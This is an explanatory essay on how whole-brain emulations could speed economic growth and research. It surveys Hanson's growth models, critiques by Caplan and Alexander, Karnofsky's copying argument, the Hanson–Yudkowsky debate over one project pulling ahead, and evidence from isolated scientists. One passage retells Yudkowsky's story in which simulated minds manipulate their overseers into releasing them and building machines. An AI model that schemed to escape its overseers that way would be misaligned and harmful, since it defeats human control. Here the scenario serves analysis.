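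In this version, if machines take over just enough work to lower labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles in 13 months. In the main model, the same change shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. If the exponent falls slightly further, to 0.24, the growth rate rises without limit.

This version shows how strong the feedback could be, but it is too sensitive to support a forecast. Shifting about one percentage point of output from workers to computers, as ordinary automation might do, is enough to turn ordinary growth into runaway growth. Hanson presented it as a demonstration and went back to fixed rates of progress to keep his estimates conservative.

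### One job at a time

Another weakness of the simplest model is that machines do no human work and then suddenly become able to do all of it. Hanson's next version ranks jobs by people's advantage over machines. Machines do every job below a certain point in the ranking, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, that point moves up.

The long-run growth formula stays almost the same, except that labour's exponent now passes to machines gradually. If the border between human and machine jobs moves into jobs where the human advantage rises steeply, growth is slower than in the simple model at first and faster towards the end. Hanson also separated hardware from software, and the main results did not change.

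The job at the border between human and machine work determines human wages. In that job, a person and a machine cost the same for the same work, so the human wage equals the cost of a machine multiplied by the human advantage in that job. Cheaper machines push wages down, but they also move people into jobs where their advantage is greater, which pushes wages up.

In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. In that time, the price of a machine falls to a quarter of its starting level, and the human advantage at the border between machine and human jobs triples. The human wage therefore falls by a quarter, even though output per person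 more than doubles.

Before such a transition, wages could rise for a long time, as they have in the past. Wages after the transition depend on the top of the ranking. They eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has a ceiling, but can recover if some work always goes to humans. In the example with human-only jobs, human labour's share of output drops from 25% to 5%. If this happened suddenly, the average wage would fall by four-fifths, but rapid economic growth would return it to its old level in five to six years.

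People who own capital would do well in any of these cases because their income would grow with the economy. But Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that people without savings, charity or government support would probably starve, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan discusses on the economics website Econlib.

### A doubling every month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts much faster growth than his 2001 model did, and for a different reason. He argues that growth would speed up mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other capital. Today, each new machine adds less to output than the last because there are too few people to run it. If factories made the operators too, the workforce would double along with the stock of machines, and output would also double as long as land and raw materials were plentiful.

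The shortfall of 0.23 in the 2001 model would then almost vanish, and falling computer prices would no longer be essential. The speed at which the whole system of factories could reproduce itself would limit growth. Innovation would matter less than it does today, since most growth would come from adding machines and workers.

Hanson used two kinds of evidence to estimate this reproduction time, the first of which came from manufacturing. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes him as saying that machine shops and factories take about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to their own. Caplan's review on Econlib includes a second example, a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. The printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took just as long to make, or in five weeks if it took ten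 times as long.

The second kind of evidence was the size of earlier jumps in growth, at the start of farming and of industry, which suggested that the economy would double in between a week and a month. Hanson assumed one month for the rest of the book, which means output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He expected this era to last only a year or two before something else replaced it. In a later, less precise forecast, which appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he said the economy may double every few months or faster after a transition of roughly a decade.

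The manufacturing evidence shows that machines can make more machines quickly, but an economy also needs mines, power stations, chip plants and buildings. The printer cannot print half of its own parts, and that half presumably includes the hardest ones to make, such as motors and chips. If those parts took a hundred times as long to make as the printed half, the printer would need about ten months to reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, considers a whole economy in which free robots or AIs have replaced every worker, so that only the physical speed of production limits growth. It concludes that such an economy could grow very fast, though a May 2026 revision that modelled the robot and computing sectors more realistically lowered the estimates moderately.

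Hanson also gave several smaller reasons to expect faster growth. Stronger competition would replace inefficient products and methods sooner. New ideas would spread faster because products would vary less and most workers would be in a few dense cities. A firm with an unusually good team could copy the whole team and quickly displace its rivals. Caplan, otherwise a severe critic, agreed with the points about competition and teams but thought these effects would add only a few percentage points to annual growth.

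In the book, Hanson also estimates that almost all wages, including the contract lawyer's, would fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities once emulations of a thousand people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to emulated minds.

### Would employers want human-like workers?

Caplan and Alexander both doubted that these workers would stay much like people. Caplan thought employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who obey without complaint, and enslave copies of them. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked hard and succeeded quickly while fearing execution. Alexander expected employers to give emulated minds the equivalent of stimulant drugs, or to take control of their reward systems, until they could think only about the task.

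In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this would make them worse at their jobs. He argued that breaks raise productivity even in highly motivated workers, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. He added that people who get on well with their colleagues often do better than those who attend only to their tasks. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, he similarly told Caplan that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that none of the dozens of productivity studies he had used suggested that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

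Caplan pointed out that Hanson's evidence is weaker for workers who could never quit than for today's workers. Studies of free employees cannot show what threats would achieve when nobody can leave. But the case for growth depends little on how well threats would work. If docile copies got more done, output would be higher, and Caplan said that robot-like workers would strengthen Hanson's point about competition. A workforce that was 30% more productive would raise output once, but the growth rate would still depend on how fast factories could add workers.

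Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before human-level AI. Engineers built cars without imitating muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings, and he expected them to build intelligence without copying the brain. Hanson treated this as a side question and claimed less expertise on it. But it matters to his 1994 argument, which assumes that human labour is still scarce when emulations arrive. If AI ended that scarcity first, growth might speed up without emulations.

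### What the economy would be producing

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what emulations would make more of every month, and for whom. He argued that retired humans could want only so many goods, and that emulations on minimal wages could not buy many luxuries. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For emulations, this means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications.

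Alexander found this prospect disturbing. He imagined an economy in which companies make batteries for trucks that carry materials to other companies, with no human customers. Such an economy could quickly build mines, railways and factories and have all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

His objection is about the value of growth, but it also affects how economists would measure growth. If statisticians counted emulations as people, they would treat the electricity that ran them as consumption and include it in national output. If they counted emulations as equipment, they would treat that electricity as a business expense and leave it out to avoid double counting. Two statistical offices could therefore report different growth rates for the same economy while the mix of spending was changing. New computers and power stations would count as investment either way, so a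 monthly doubling of both would still show up in the output figures.

Topher Hallquist, another reader, raised the opposite problem. Suppose that a century from now the average income buys eight times as much basic food as today, an increase of a little over 2% a year. Suppose also that restaurant meals cost hardly more than eating at home, and a robot butler costs about as much as a washing machine. An economist who used food prices to measure growth would find an ordinary rate, but one who looked at what people could buy might find a much higher one.

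### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, and that zoning rules alone could be enough. Hanson could reply that an emulation economy would start wherever the laws were most favourable, but Caplan thought even the most permissive countries have plenty of regulations, especially for technologies that threaten powerful interests. He added that natural resources and good locations would run short, and that if emulations were bad at any essential task, people would have to do it at human speed.

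He also argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a forecast like this needs overwhelming evidence, and he thought a 3D printer and two past jumps in growth fell far short. In a shorter post on Econlib (2016), he wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI. Elias Hakansson replied in the comments that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that doubling these every month seemed reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked which piece of infrastructure no amount of technical progress could double in a year.

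In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people overcame them. They would have a strong motive to do so again, because the first city or country to succeed might quickly dominate the world. He suspected that Caplan's low probability came from intuition and that in 1900 Caplan would have thought space flight just as unlikely.

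In a rejoinder about *The Age of Em* on his site, Bet On It, Caplan argued that doubling output every month would mean overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He put the chance of emulations within a century at perhaps 1%. Even if they arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that output would start doubling every month. He accused Hanson of applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth data would agree with him.

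Caplan accepts most of Hanson's forecast about jobs but rejects his forecast about growth. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Caplan seems to accept that standard models can produce far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan also agrees that few humans could earn wages in competition with emulations. But he would be amazed if the growth rate even doubled.

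Delays do most damage to the fastest growth forecasts, as Caplan says, but they would not bring growth back to normal. Suppose factories could double the economy every month if new equipment started work immediately. If each new machine had to wait a year for permits, output would still double about every five months. The same delay would lengthen an 18-month doubling time only to about 26 months. Growth in the first economy would fall to 7% a year only if each new machine stood idle for about 68 years. Caplan's claim that emulations would add only a few percentage points to annual growth therefore depends less on slow permits than on outright bans and on inputs that nobody can multiply.

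## The case for faster growth through faster research

Hanson's main model keeps technical progress at 1% a year even while the number of emulations grows by about 80% a year. Some of those emulations would presumably be scientists and engineers, and their discoveries would add to growth. Unlike a new drill, which helps one mine, a better drill design can be used by every mine in the world, so emulations could raise output in all the other sectors even if they worked only in research.

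### Outside the time chamber

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* names five differences that favour an emulation over a researcher in the time chamber.

An emulation could stay in contact with the world. Web pages would seem to load slowly, but it could still look up a missing figure or order a part, whereas someone in the chamber has to wait until the door opens. Contact with people would help less. At a speed-up of 365, a colleague who took a day to answer an email would keep the emulation waiting for a year of its own time, as long as the worst delay in the chamber.

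During such waits, the emulation could turn to another project or slow down to ordinary speed. Gwern compares this with chip makers putting several processors on one chip, so that computers could do more things at once, when they could no longer make each processor much faster. Switching tasks saves the emulation's time, but it doesn't shorten the waits, so a project with many of them would still take years.

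People in the chamber have to bring a year's supplies with them. Emulations would run on hardware in the ordinary world, supplied by its power stations and chip factories, so many more of them could run at high speed. An emulation would then have equally fast colleagues, who could answer its questions within what it experienced as hours.

Engineers might also improve an emulation by adding hardware or adjusting its software, while a person in the chamber stays much the same. This is the least certain of the five differences, because engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it and might then struggle to improve it.

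The last difference is ageing. Someone who worked in the chamber every day would finish a forty-year career in forty days. An emulation sped up 365 times could keep working until it reached the mental limits Hanson feared, which might take up to three calendar years.

### Copying people who have ideas

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky considers what copying people would do even without speeding them up. He imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people, at some cost per copy. A biologist such as Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on CRISPR, has more ideas than she has time to test, but copies of her could follow up all of them. Other copies could retrain as physicists or chemists and still find it easy to work with the rest.

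Karnofsky's main argument is that copying emulated minds would restore a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. He argues that this loop drove growth until people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Since then, extra output has mostly made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth has stopped accelerating.

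In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of output in the first year. Every 10 units pay for one more copy, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise output per person by 5%. If ideas stay in proportion to people, output doubles in under five years and reaches six times its starting level in the tenth year, which is fast but not yet explosive. By the eighteenth year, output is about 4,000 times its starting level. The numbers eventually become too large for the spreadsheet, whereas in a version where the population grows at a steady rate, they stay within its limits for about a thousand years.

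In the example, the thousandth idea is no harder to find than the first. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find, in which case progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty does. He still thinks the economy could double every year or every month until it ran short of energy or materials.

Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* extends the argument to emulations. An emulation could make hundreds of copies of itself, have each try a different approach to a problem, then make many more copies of the most successful. Managers could speed up or slow down whole teams so that every part of a project finished on time. Cold Takes considers emulations' lack of human bodies a minor handicap. To keep the loop going, they would need to produce more computers, which they could do by designing chips and directing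 robots that mined metal, ran factories and made solar panels. That assumes robots capable of such work, which emulations might have to invent first.

Research on minds could speed up more than most fields. To find out whether meditation helps people, psychologists now have to recruit many volunteers and hope that the differences between them average out. An emulation could make a copy of itself, have the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and compare the two. The subject would run as fast as the researcher, so slow biological processes wouldn't delay the study.

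### Getting more from the same data

Fast researchers could study the results they already had while they waited for an experiment. Yudkowsky imagines how far this could go in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein, stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a picture, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. More pictures follow every ten years, and physicists work out much of the physics of another universe from the first few.

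The senders turn out not to be very intelligent, and they are apparently running Earth as a simulation. Half a billion years pass on Earth in three of the senders' days. In that time, humanity studies their psychology, persuades them to let it onto their internet, reads their physics papers and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein got far less out of his data than it contained. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have come up with general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

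The story shows more about superintelligence than about emulations. Its humans run about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, while an emulation with a speed-up of 365 would do three years of thinking in the same three days. The humans are also cleverer than the aliens, whereas an emulation is only as clever as its original. Even so, the humans still need new data. After the first picture, the best minds on Earth work for ten years and still need the second picture to decide between two rival theories. But the physicists have prepared so well that its first 128 flickers, about two minutes' worth, are enough. An emulation with years to prepare for each experiment might also learn more from it.

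### An equation for discovery

Growth economists often describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of knowledge to the effort that goes into finding it. A version with a term for speed is:

yearly growth of ideas = θ × s × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of useful ideas, N is the number of researchers, and s is how fast they think and work compared with people today. The constant θ covers everything else, including talent and equipment. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. Speed has no such exponent because speeding up researchers adds no colleagues whose work they might duplicate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and is unrelated to the β in Hanson's growth model.

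Suppose that λ is 0.75 and β is 3. These values are only illustrative. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, N^λ grows by 3% a year. Ideas can then grow by 1% a year, because A^β also grows by 3% and the two cancel out. In general:

long-run growth of ideas = λ × growth rate of N ÷ β

This result does not depend on s or the size of N. If every researcher suddenly worked 365 times as fast and never had to wait for anything, there would be a huge burst of discovery, but it would fade.

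| Years after the speed-up | Yearly growth of ideas | Stock of ideas compared with no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365% | the same |
| 1 | 31% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 3.8% | 4.6 times |
| 50 | 1.3% | 6.6 times |
| 100 | 1.1% | 7.0 times |

Researchers use up the easier discoveries quickly, and growth returns towards 1% a year. The stock of ideas ends up about seven times as large as it would have been, which is a level effect. Multiplying the number of researchers by 365 once, then letting it grow by 4% a year as before, also produces a level effect and makes the stock about 4.4 times as large.

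By contrast, a permanent rise in the growth rate of N raises the growth rate of ideas in proportion. If the number of researchers grows by 8% a year instead of 4%, ideas eventually grow by 2% a year instead of 1%. If it grows by 80% a year, like the emulated workforce in Hanson's model, ideas grow by 20% a year. This would be a growth effect for as long as factories could keep adding researchers at that rate.

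In Karnofsky's loop, output determines how many researchers there are. Suppose that land and other fixed inputs have an exponent of 0.23, as in Hanson's model, and that the cost of a copy and its hardware stays the same. Doubling the stock of ideas then eventually raises output about 20-fold, because the extra output pays for more machines and emulations, which produce still more. If a fixed share of emulations do research, the number of researchers also rises about 20-fold. With λ at 0.75, they make discoveries 9.6 times as fast.

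If β is 3, ideas have meanwhile become 8 times as hard to find, so growth is about 20% faster after each doubling of the stock of ideas. If β is 4, ideas have become 16 times as hard to find and growth is 40% slower. The loop therefore accelerates growth only when λ divided by β is greater than 0.23. Karnofsky's argument works only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly enough to meet this condition, and copying doesn't guarantee that.

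### Copies against speed

An owner with enough hardware to run 365 emulations at ordinary speed could instead run one emulation 365 times as fast. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Hanson's middle estimate was that memory would be a large part of the cost only for emulations running at about a ten-billionth of human speed. At ordinary speeds and above, an hour of thought would therefore cost about the same from a fast emulation as from an extra copy, as long as the hardware could handle the speed.

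With λ at 0.75, 365 copies achieve as much as 84 researchers who never duplicate one another's work. One emulation running at 365 times human speed matches 365 such researchers if it never has to wait for the outside world. But if waiting makes up 1% of the time the work would take at human speed, Amdahl's law implies that the emulation matches only 79. The two options are equal when that share is about 0.9%.

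Combining the two often works better than either alone. This table shows how many researchers each arrangement would match in output, assuming the hardware stands idle while an emulation waits.

| Share of the work spent waiting | 365 copies at ordinary speed | One emulation at 365 times | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 365 | 365 (one emulation at 365 times) |
| 1% | 84 | 79 | 152 (11 emulations at 33 times) |
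| 10% | 84 | 9.8 | 92 (122 emulations at 3 times) |

A laboratory that spends a tenth of its time waiting for cells to grow should buy many emulations that run only a little faster than people, while a group of mathematicians should buy fewer, faster ones. Emulations that paused during waits and let others use their hardware would get more done than these figures indicate.

There is little good evidence about the value of λ. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that science benefits much more from extra time than from extra people. The number of scientists has risen enormously, yet progress between 1970 and 2010 seems to him no greater than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that this is a rough impression of fields he mostly doesn't know.

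He also points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He takes this to mean that the most valuable discoveries have to come one after another. Carl Shulman, who read a draft, suggested that Intel might instead be waiting for discoveries from outside the company.

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team of over 50,000 people on the internet, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. The game may also understate the value of having more people, because the whole team worked on the same move, whereas scientists can work on different problems.

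Slow progress despite more scientists could have several causes, with different consequences for emulations. If problems are getting harder, β is high, which reduces the long-run benefit of both speed and copying. If discoveries have to come in sequence, λ is low, which makes copying less useful but doesn't reduce the value of speed. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions. He suspects, for instance, that a field has room for only a few "heroes" and that other talented people stop trying when those places seem taken. Emulated scientists might well have the same habits, since they would be copies of people.

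Copying could also change λ. Thousands of copies of one scientist would tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. But copying might also raise it by making knowledge easier to share. People who work together now have to pass on what they know through speech and writing, while a team of emulations could train one member and copy her, so that everyone started with the same knowledge.

Yudkowsky's best evidence for the value of speed is that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main constraint, researchers would keep it running, as astronomers do with large telescopes. This suggests that the main constraint in most fields is researchers' time. But many experiments continue unattended overnight, so equipment may be in use even when a laboratory is closed.

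### How fast one emulation could run

The true limit on an emulation's speed-up could be much higher or lower than 365. Gwern mentions a calculation that puts it at around 25 million, based on how much faster transistors switch than neurons fire. A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so a brain can complete at most about 100 steps in sequence each second, while a processor can complete billions. But a processor needs many steps to simulate one neuron, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons, so a fast emulation would need a very large number of processors working together.

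Those processors would have to exchange signals. When engineers divide a brain among more processors, each has less to compute between messages and spends more of its time waiting. It helps that the brain's signals travel at only tens of metres per second, so a processor handling a small block of tissue mostly needs data from those handling neighbouring blocks. But smaller blocks have more surface relative to their volume, so messages still become a larger part of the work. Eventually, adding another processor would no longer make the emulation faster, though it could help run a second emulation.

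Faster processors would avoid some of this, but they produce more heat. Gwern notes that an ordinary chip running at 2 to 4 billion cycles a second could run at over 5 billion with powerful cooling, which is at most a few times faster. According to Yudkowsky, the speed of a single processor hardly rose between 2004 and 2013. The engineer Keith Henson argued that data centres full of uploaded minds would eventually have to move to the deep sea because of the heat.

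Once emulations reached any such ceiling, s would stop rising, and the effect of speed on ideas would fade, as in the table of bursts above. Any lasting effect on growth would then have to come from copying, since the number of emulations could keep growing until energy or materials ran short.

### Would one group keep the gains?

Emulated researchers would be especially good at improving emulations, since they could study their own software. The whole economy would grow faster if their improvements spread, but if they stayed secret, one company or government might grow much faster than everyone else.

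*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange about this from November 2008. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, runaway improvement in machine intelligence. Hanson began his post "Emulations Go Foom" by arguing that no investor would fund a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success, even though it might be worthwhile for society. He expected that when the price fell below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade.

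News of the first working emulation would then attract enormous investment. Hanson thought there were few ways to build one, so rivals could soon copy a successful method, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Developers would cut the cost of running an emulation, perhaps by a factor of hundreds or thousands, mostly through many small improvements. Somebody would start selling emulations as soon as they were cheaper than the workers in some profession. Fast emulations would work on better emulations and chips, and the whole economy would settle into a faster growth rate. Growth would not keep accelerating, because the easiest improvements would come first.

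Shulman replied in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that the leading project might have good reason not to sell. As soon as an emulation cost less than a human engineer, the project could fill its own laboratory with copies of its best engineers. A few thousand people would have been enough to get that far, but with a large share of a country's data centres, the project could run millions of copies, and each improvement would let it run more.

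He expressed this in a simple equation:

yearly gain in knowledge = hardware × researchers per unit of hardware

Knowledge here means the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. As it accumulates, the same hardware can run more researchers, who then add to knowledge faster. Shulman argued that only a very particular relation between knowledge and the number of researchers the hardware can run would produce steady doubling, and that ten times as much hardware would then cause an immediate explosion.

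The equation supports a more limited conclusion. With ten times as much hardware, a project gets through the same series of improvements in a tenth of the time. But if later improvements are so hard to find that progress keeps slowing, extra hardware won't make it accelerate. In the equation, a million copies working for one year also equal one researcher working for a million years. But with λ at 0.75, the copies would do the work of only about 32,000 researchers. That would still be several times the workforce Shulman imagined for the original project, so he could be right about a rapid burst even if it didn't last.

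Hanson called Shulman's argument a "basic economic confusion". He argued that the project could have rented out every copy it used in its own laboratory, so its researchers would not really be cheap. Yudkowsky answered that the project would get its emulations "wholesale" while others paid retail prices. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that this required secure contracts, and that governments would seize any such technology once they understood it.

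Hanson is right that the leader gives up immediate rental income by keeping its emulations in-house, but it might still do so because their research could extend a monopoly worth far more. Even a rival that borrowed money to hire researchers couldn't hire the leader's emulations unless the leader rented them out. Whether forgoing the rent is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how long the leader could keep its methods secret.

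Shulman thought that copies of a few loyal people, all with the same aims, would keep secrets better than ordinary employees. Hanson doubted this because even twins fight and political movements split into factions. He also expected profit-seeking firms to choose people for their skills instead of their loyalty.

Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s, as evidence that inventions spread. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. The ideas became widely important, but the team never got far ahead of others, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. A few million emulations could form such a community inside one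 organisation, so the comparison is weaker for Shulman's project than for a small start-up.

Yudkowsky compared the situation with the evolution of humans, who left chimpanzees far behind although the two species share most of their genes. Hanson replied that chimpanzees had no way to acquire the human improvements, whereas people often copy one another's inventions. Yudkowsky thought improvements to a machine's mind would be more like the genetic kind, because a human brain can't install them. This is a good point about humans competing with machines, but it doesn't apply to two competing groups of emulations. If both use similar brain models, each could steal or rediscover the other's software improvements.

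Yudkowsky did not consider emulations very dramatic, since they would be people in silicon with the usual human weaknesses. He objected to Hanson's assumption that emulations could become much cheaper to run while their minds stayed the same. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper to run without driving it mad would also know enough to make it more intelligent. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, so engineers could remove some of it without understanding much about thought.

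The leader's advantage would depend on how fast it improved during its lead. A year's lead would make it about 1.6 times as capable as its nearest rival if its research capacity doubled every 18 months, and about 4,000 times as capable if that capacity doubled every month. Until the leader sold its inventions or services, though, even growth that fast would show up in world output mainly as spending on computers and electricity.

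## What isolated research groups show

Gwern argues that a fast emulation would escape most of the time chamber's drawbacks because it could talk to the world and to equally fast colleagues. Critics picture a more isolated mind. One reader of Gwern's essay guessed that a lone scientist without feedback or experiments would not do much more in 365 years than in one. Nobody can test this on emulations, but researchers have measured some of the effects of isolation on groups of people cut off from one another by wars, rising seas and laboratory games.

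### How long a wait would feel

An emulation experiences every outside delay multiplied by its speed-up.

| Outside event | Time it takes | Felt at 10 times | Felt at 365 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal crosses the Atlantic and returns | 0.06 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Web page loads | 1 second | 10 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Person speaks a short sentence | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 30 minutes |
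| Meeting with people | 1 hour | 10 hours | 15 days |
| Colleague replies the next day | 1 day | 10 days | 1 year |
| Journal reviews a paper | 3 months | 2.5 years | 91 years |

An emulation running at 10 times human speed could still work with people, but slowly, as if by letter. At 365 times, it could not hold a conversation with a human colleague and would have to treat them more like a reference source that is occasionally updated.

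Hanson noted in 1994 that signal delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast minds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. For two emulations running at 365 times human speed to talk without noticing a pause of more than a fifth of a second, their hardware has to be within about 55 kilometres of each other. At a million times human speed, the limit is about 20 metres. The faster a community of emulations ran, the closer together its members would therefore have to be.

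Hanson thought this was feasible. He imagined emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall, running about 260 times as fast as people and using 16 watts each, and suggested that billions could live and work in one high-rise building. One billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large power stations. His design also relies on molecular-scale computers that nobody has built. Emulations running in ordinary data centres would not need bodies, so the argument for fast communities doesn't depend on his design.

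An example shows how much equally fast colleagues would help. Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and 100 replies, which have to come one after another and each take a colleague a day to write. At human speed, the project lasts 465 days.

| Who answers the 100 questions | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| People answer all of them | 101 days | 4.6 |
| Fast colleagues answer 90, people answer 10 | 11 days | 41 |
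| Fast colleagues answer 99, a person answers 1 | 2.3 days | 205 |
| Fast colleagues answer all of them | 1.3 days | 365 |

The thinking takes one day in every row. Replacing most of the human colleagues makes the project many times faster, but even one question that only a person can answer removes almost half of the possible speed-up. The benefit depends on how close the fast community is to being self-sufficient. The first emulations would work mostly with people, so they would gain little until the fast communities Hanson expected had formed. Grace reports that Hanson also expects emulations to run at many different speeds, with some living whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought. Those groups would be as cut off from each other as they were from people.

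### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War split most of the world's leading scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central powers, led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this split to measure what happens to researchers when foreign work stops reaching them. After the war, Allied scientists kept Central scientists out of most international associations and conferences, a boycott that formally lasted until 1926.

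Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue on arrival, so the delivery delays are known. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature*, from the same side in the war as Harvard, rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

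An emulation running at a speed-up of 365 would experience these delays of 26 days and 500 days while 1.7 hours and 33 hours, respectively, passed outside. If it hears from outside colleagues within two hours, it gets its news about as promptly as an American chemist did in 1913. If it hears the following afternoon, its wait feels about as long as the chemist's did in 1917.

After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from their own country. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that most scientists were unaware of the newer work, not refusing to credit it. The two camps' research topics also became less similar, judging by the words in their papers' titles.

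To find out whether this reduced scientific output, Iaria and his co-authors followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. For instance, work from the other camp, mostly German, had received 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research, but only 6% of American biologists'. The war disrupted both groups, so comparing them removes much of the war's general effect.

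Scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work published noticeably less after 1914. The estimates suggest that American biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to that of biologists. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on enemy research, and their output fell by 55% relative to a field that relied only on research from home. Dependent scientists also produced less research that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in American patents.

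The loss was at least twice as large where scientists relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign research as where they relied on the top 3%. Scientists who had published more than the median lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below it, though they also had more papers to lose.

To test other explanations, Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, allowed for war deaths, and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. The result held each time. One weakness is that scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries also seemed to publish less, though the drop was about half as large. In the main comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two groups about 14% of the time. With a broader definition of leading research and stricter controls, that figure drops below 1%.

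The dependent fields had still not caught up by 1930, which is also odd, because by 1927 the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Either a decade of missed work did lasting harm or something besides late journals was holding these fields back.

Even so, the losses are small next to the speed-up. If isolation reduced emulated researchers' output by a third, a speed-up of 365 would still amount to about 245. If it reduced their output by 55%, the speed-up would amount to about 164. The war therefore doesn't support the idea that a mind cut off from outsiders would need centuries to do what it would otherwise do in a year. But these scientists kept their laboratories, libraries, students and nearby colleagues, and most kept in touch with several friendly countries. A lone emulation would lose much more, so the wartime losses can't be taken as an upper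 limit.

An emulation running at 365 times human speed would also see only one day's worth of new outside research in each year it lived through, even if it read every paper the moment it appeared. The war did not cause this problem, because German laboratories kept producing a year's worth of chemistry every year and the journals eventually arrived.

Whether isolation would matter for emulations depends on who produces the leading work. A field with 10,000 human researchers does about as many hours of research as 27 emulations running at 365 times human speed, so even a small fast team could soon produce most of the new work in its subject. It would then resemble the scientists who relied on research from their own country. German physics was in roughly that position in the 1920s. Organisers kept German scientists out of about half of all international conferences in 1924 and 1925, yet Werner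 Heisenberg worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics in 1925. He had strong colleagues in Germany and close ties to Niels Bohr's institute in neutral Copenhagen. The comparison is weakest on variety, because 27 minds can't hold as many different ideas as 10,000.

### Lost skills and small populations

Small groups that are isolated for much longer can lose skills and tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years before Europeans arrived, leaving a population of several thousand with no outside contact. Tasmanians seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish during that time, and their tools were much simpler than those of mainland Australians when Europeans arrived.

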